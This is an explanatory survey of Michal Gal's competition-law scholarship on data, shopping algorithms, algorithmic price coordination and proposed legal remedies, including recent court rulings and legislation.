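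In March 2026, the Haifa Center for Law and Technology announced that Gal had won the Cheshin Award for Senior Researcher (*New prize*, 2026). A foundation in memory of the Supreme Court justice Shneur Zalman Cheshin gives the award together with the law faculty of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem (University of Haifa, *Dr. Maayan Sudai is a recipient of the Cheshin Award*, 2023). The Center praised Gal's contribution to the understanding of competition law and policy but did not single out any work.

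## The move to data and algorithms, from 2016

In 2016, the year she became president of ASCOLA, Gal published *The Hidden Costs of Free Goods* with the American economist Daniel Rubinfeld. Competition authorities usually look for harm in prices, which is difficult when a search engine or social network charges its users nothing. Gal and Rubinfeld argued that people still give something up in return for such products, for example their data. A price of zero can also bias their choices, so a better service that charges a dollar may struggle against a free one, even if the paid service collects far less information about its users.

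Gal next studied whether a newcomer could get the data it needed to compete. Gal and Rubinfeld's *Access Barriers to Big Data* (2017) examined the obstacles to collecting, storing, analyzing and using data. In a note for the OECD that June, Gal gave Google's database as an example of one that competitors cannot easily copy or rebuild, which can keep them out of a market. Some of these barriers have since fallen. Gal and Padilla point out that newer algorithms can work with less data, or learn from synthetic data that other algorithms produce. In 2019 Gal and Rubinfeld wrote about common standards for data, and in 2021 Gal contributed to the OECD's work on data portability, which lets users move their data from one service to another.

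### Software that shops

Most legal writing on commercial algorithms at the time was about the software that sellers use. Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Algorithmic Consumers*, asked what would happen when buyers had software too. A price comparison site finds offers and leaves the decision to the shopper, but an algorithmic consumer handles the whole purchase. It collects and analyzes data on what its user needs and what is for sale, picks a product, and then negotiates, pays and arranges delivery. In the article's example, sensors in a bag of pet food show that it is running low, and the software orders more. If the owner has just adopted a second pet, the software predicts that the household will need twice as much.

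Such software can compare many more offers than a person has time for, read contract terms that most people skip, and avoid impulse purchases such as the chocolate next to the cash register. It could also give buyers some power over sellers. In a short article from May 2017, Gal suggested that a program buying for many people could refuse to pay above a certain price, or always place some of its orders with a new supplier to encourage others to enter the market.

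Large orders also make tacit coordination harder to sustain. A seller has little reason to cut its price by a dollar if it may win only ten extra sales before its rivals' software matches the cut, but much more reason if the cut wins an order for 10,000 units. In *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination* (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, 2023), Gal added that a large buying group could negotiate offline, so that the other sellers never see the discount and do not retaliate.

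Pooling orders also hides how much each person is willing to pay, which makes it harder for sellers to charge people different prices. Gal mentions a seller that charges a law professor more than a student for the same book. If pooling forces the seller to set one price for both, the student may pay more than before.

The software also creates risks. Gal and Elkin-Koren describe a Swiss exhibition for which two artists gave a shopping program $100 a week to spend on illegal online markets, without knowing what it would choose. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills and a fake Louis Vuitton handbag. More ordinary programs might rely too heavily on past purchases and keep buying what a person used to like. They would hold much personal data, which hackers could steal, and their users would often be unable to tell whether a choice was good.

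That last problem matters most if the software's owner has other interests. Amazon, for example, both sells goods and supplies a digital assistant. Large platforms can also decide which shopping programs reach users through their app stores, and many websites block automated visitors. Gal thought regulators might have to limit this blocking. A very large buying group could also cause harm by pushing prices so low that suppliers stay out of the market.

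### From small economies to pricing software

Gal's two 2017 papers on sellers' algorithms drew directly on her earlier field. Both start from the economist George Stigler's three conditions for coordination: firms must be able to reach an understanding on terms that suit all of them, detect any firm that departs from them, and threaten retaliation. It must also be hard for newcomers to enter the market, or their competition will bring the high prices down.

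Both papers cite chapter 5 of *Competition Policy for Small Market Economies* to explain which markets meet these conditions. The May article lists market structure, the product, how firms sell it, and the firms' "personality". The OECD note adds the nature of demand, since a seller whose sales fall may not know whether customers are buying less or a rival has secretly cut its price, and may start a price war if it guesses wrong.

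Pricing software can help with each condition. It can work out a jointly profitable price for many sellers, check competitors' prices constantly and respond to a cut at once. It may also be better than people at telling a rival's price cut from a dip in demand. Gal calls an algorithm a "recipe for action" because rivals who can see how it works, or infer it from past prices, know how the firm will react.

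Gal became somewhat more cautious between the two papers. In May she wrote that coordination no longer required an oligopoly, but in June she wrote that algorithms could "potentially" overcome that requirement. She added that the effect of algorithms should be judged against the same digital market without them. For instance, online shopping can make demand harder to predict, which makes coordination harder whether or not firms use pricing software.

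### Can algorithms make an illegal agreement?

In *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements*, Gal (2019) examined how far existing law could deal with the problem. Some cases are easy, such as that of David Topkins, an online poster seller whom the US Department of Justice charged with price fixing in 2015. He and other sellers had agreed on prices and then programmed their software to apply them. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), proposed a simple test for such cases. If "a guy named Bob" can replace the word "algorithm" in a description of the conduct, the ordinary rules apply. Ohlhausen thought existing law could handle the issues algorithms raised because they were familiar ones.

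Gal disagreed, because some algorithms can coordinate without an agreement between firms. Each firm might separately write software that takes its rivals' reactions into account. Or it might set a learning algorithm to maximize profit, and the algorithm might learn on its own that coordination is profitable. Gal did not think that firms should escape responsibility merely because the software had learned the strategy. Programmers choose the software's goal and training examples, and can prohibit certain actions. But holding firms liable still requires proof of an agreement.

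American courts require plus factors, meaning evidence beyond parallel prices. One kind is a facilitating practice, which is avoidable conduct that makes coordination easier. A shop's promise to match any lower price can be one, even though it sounds like a benefit to customers. Rivals learn from the promise that a discount will win them nothing, and customers have a reason to report rivals' discounts to the shop.

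Gal proposed to judge algorithms in the same way, by asking up to three questions:

1. Does the algorithm make it noticeably easier to reach or maintain a jointly profitable price? If not, it is legal.
2. Is there a neutral or pro-competitive reason for using it? If not, it is illegal.
3. Do its benefits outweigh the harm, and do they depend on the feature that helps firms coordinate? If so, it is legal. Otherwise it is illegal.

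A court could apply these questions to each part of a program. For example, a firm might keep software that manages its stock and remove only the function that helps it coordinate prices.

She also identified warning signs that should lead to an investigation. Competitors might deliberately choose similar algorithms, data or training examples even when better ones are available. A firm might show its algorithm to rivals, or lock it to make it hard to change, which makes a threat to match price cuts more believable.

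A careful firm can avoid all of these. If it buys the best software and data it can find and tells nobody how they work, its rivals may still learn its pricing rule by watching its prices. Gal also draws on Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow's "paradox of proof." The easier it is to coordinate in a market, the less firms need to communicate and the less evidence they leave. Parallel prices that once would have been hard to explain without a secret deal may now have an innocent explanation.

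Gal did not want courts to treat every algorithm that helps firms coordinate as evidence of an agreement, because many also cut costs. She suggested reconsidering whether the law should require an agreement at all when conduct tends to harm competition and has no offsetting benefit. Dropping that requirement would revive some of the difficulties with Richard Posner's old proposal to punish tacit collusion. Posner had abandoned the proposal by 2014 because he doubted that its benefits would exceed its costs.

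### How serious is the threat?

Other scholars doubted that algorithms would coordinate much in practice. Ashwin Ittoo and Nicolas Petit argued in 2017 that real markets are too complicated for most pricing software, and that algorithms help only where firms were already close to coordinating. Thibault Schrepel went further in 2020, calling algorithmic collusion fundamentally unimportant for competition law because there were few cases and no conclusive empirical studies.

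In her 2023 article, Gal answered mainly by citing newer research. Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated markets in which each seller used an algorithm that learned by trial and error. They programmed each algorithm only to maximize its own profit, and the algorithms could not communicate. Prices almost always ended up well above the competitive level, though below the monopoly price. When the researchers forced a price down, the algorithms soon returned to high prices. They had learned to punish price cuts, much as the theory of repeated games predicts.

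The best evidence from a real market came from German gas stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found no effect when a station without local competitors adopted pricing software, or when only one of two competing stations did. When both did, they earned substantially more. Gal describes this as a price rise of 9 to 28 percent, but the study's figures are for margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. On a margin of 10 cents a liter, a 28 percent increase is less than 3 cents. The researchers had to infer from other data when each station started using the software.

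Gal reasonably replied to Schrepel's point about the lack of cases that nobody should expect many lawsuits over algorithmic coordination if it is legal. But the lack of lawsuits does not show that the problem is common either. To Ittoo and Petit, she replied that many markets might already be close to coordination, and that the technical obstacles were shrinking as software improved. She acknowledged that the simulated algorithms took a long time to learn, and that studies had so far shown only that coordination was possible in simple markets for standardized goods. These studies are better evidence for her claim that the risk is real than for any estimate of its size.

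### Four remedies

Banning pricing algorithms would lose their benefits, and making them public could help rivals coordinate. Gal therefore looked for ways to change the market in which the algorithms operate. Her first remedy was the shopping software that she and Elkin-Koren had described.

The second was stricter merger control. Authorities had usually assumed that coordination was unlikely in a market with more than three firms. If algorithms make coordination possible among more sellers, some mergers that cut the number of firms from five to four also deserve attention. Authorities should also look at purchases of small companies whose main asset is an algorithm or a dataset. These companies may have too little revenue for the deal to require reporting, so Gal favored an additional threshold based on the price paid, as in Germany.

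But the same reasoning can favor a merger. Suppose a market has room for three firms of efficient size, but algorithms can keep prices high with as many as six. Blocking mergers there might preserve six inefficient firms without lowering prices. Gal also noted that firms already able to coordinate legally have less need to merge to raise prices, so those that do merge may be seeking lower costs.

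Her third remedy adapts the idea of the maverick from her 2001 article. The government, or a large group of consumers, pays one existing supplier to run a "disruptive algorithm" that charges low prices for a time. The suppliers can keep their high prices if they all refuse, but each has a reason to accept first because it knows a rival might take the subsidy and win its customers. An auction could reveal the smallest subsidy the government needs to pay.

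Like the original maverick, the supplier needs enough capacity to win over many customers, unless rivals' software cannot detect its limits. Its product must also be similar to theirs and stay on the market long enough for it to expand. Unlike the human managers in the 2001 plan, rival algorithms can be tested in a simulation first. Gal found the German study somewhat encouraging because one station without pricing software seemed to keep a local market competitive. But that station was an ordinary business, and the study did not test a subsidized price cutter.

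Under the fourth remedy, an authority that detects coordinated high prices picks one seller and forbids it to change its price for a while. The others can then undercut that seller without fear that it will respond. In Gal's example, five firms each have a 20 percent chance of a freeze that would cost them $1 million. Each firm's expected loss is $200,000, so it should be willing to give up as much as $200,000 in profit by lowering its price to avoid a freeze.

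Gal's proposal reverses Sagi's, which would freeze the prices of a price cutter's rivals. She worried that Sagi's version could drive out less efficient firms and leave fewer competitors. Under her own version, the government would forbid a company to lower its price, which is awkward. The other sellers might also hold back, because each could be the next to have its price frozen. Gal called the idea a thought exercise and recommended the other three more seriously, although she was more comfortable with a disruptive algorithm run by market participants than with one run by the government.

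### Which rules need to change

By 2024 Gal was asking how algorithms affect competition law as a whole. Gal and Padilla start from the fact that legal rules rest on assumptions about how often conduct does harm. A strict rule will sometimes punish harmless conduct, a lenient one will miss some harmful conduct, and investigating each case costs money. Algorithms can change all three costs. Gal and Padilla identify six possible results:

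- The law needs a stricter rule.
- The existing rule still works.
- The rule can stay the same, but authorities should use it more often.
- The law needs a more lenient rule.
- The law needs a new prohibition.
- Authorities need different indicators of harm.

Predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to drive out a competitor, may need stricter treatment when firms use algorithms. American courts require proof that the firm is likely to recover its losses later, partly because they regard the strategy as rarely profitable. But an algorithm can offer the low price only to customers who might switch to the competitor and charge everyone else the full price, which makes the strategy much cheaper and harder to detect. Exchanges of old sales data may also need stricter treatment. Competitors can generally share this data because it reveals little about their current plans, but an algorithm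 may be able to use it to work out how a rival sets prices.

Authorities in many countries block a merger that would harm customers in any one market, even if customers elsewhere gain more. Algorithms that set personal prices can divide customers into very small markets, so almost any merger might harm somebody. Merger law may therefore need to become more lenient, and Gal and Padilla discuss letting authorities approve a merger when its overall benefit to consumers clearly exceeds the harm that cannot otherwise be prevented.

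For algorithmic coordination, they suggest making more use of an existing European rule that allows authorities to treat several firms as jointly dominant. Gal had doubted this approach in 2023 because high prices alone are not an abuse in the United States. It is more promising where the law forbids dominant firms to exploit their customers, but authorities would then have to decide when a price is unfair, a problem Gal and Dahan had raised.

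American law has concentrated on competitors that use the same pricing service. In October 2023 a federal court dismissed a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the hotels had to accept the software's recommendations. Gal and Padilla thought the ruling was too lenient, because a hotel that knows the same program advises its rivals may follow the advice even if it does not have to. They supported a 2024 Senate bill under which courts would presume a price-fixing agreement when competitors share sensitive information through an algorithm in order to raise prices.

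The hotels also won on appeal in August 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, is stricter. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. These measures do not cover Gal's hardest case, in which each firm has its own software and the programs learn to coordinate without sharing anything.

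In 2025 Gal returned to software that helps buyers. She and Amit Zac ran an experiment on AI recommenders, which suggest products to shoppers. With Raz Agranat, she argued that markets for AI agents, which can act for their users as well as advise them, may tip toward a few firms, as an early lead attracts more users and becomes hard to reverse. Shoppers who use agents to protect themselves from powerful sellers could then come to depend on the few firms that supply the agents.
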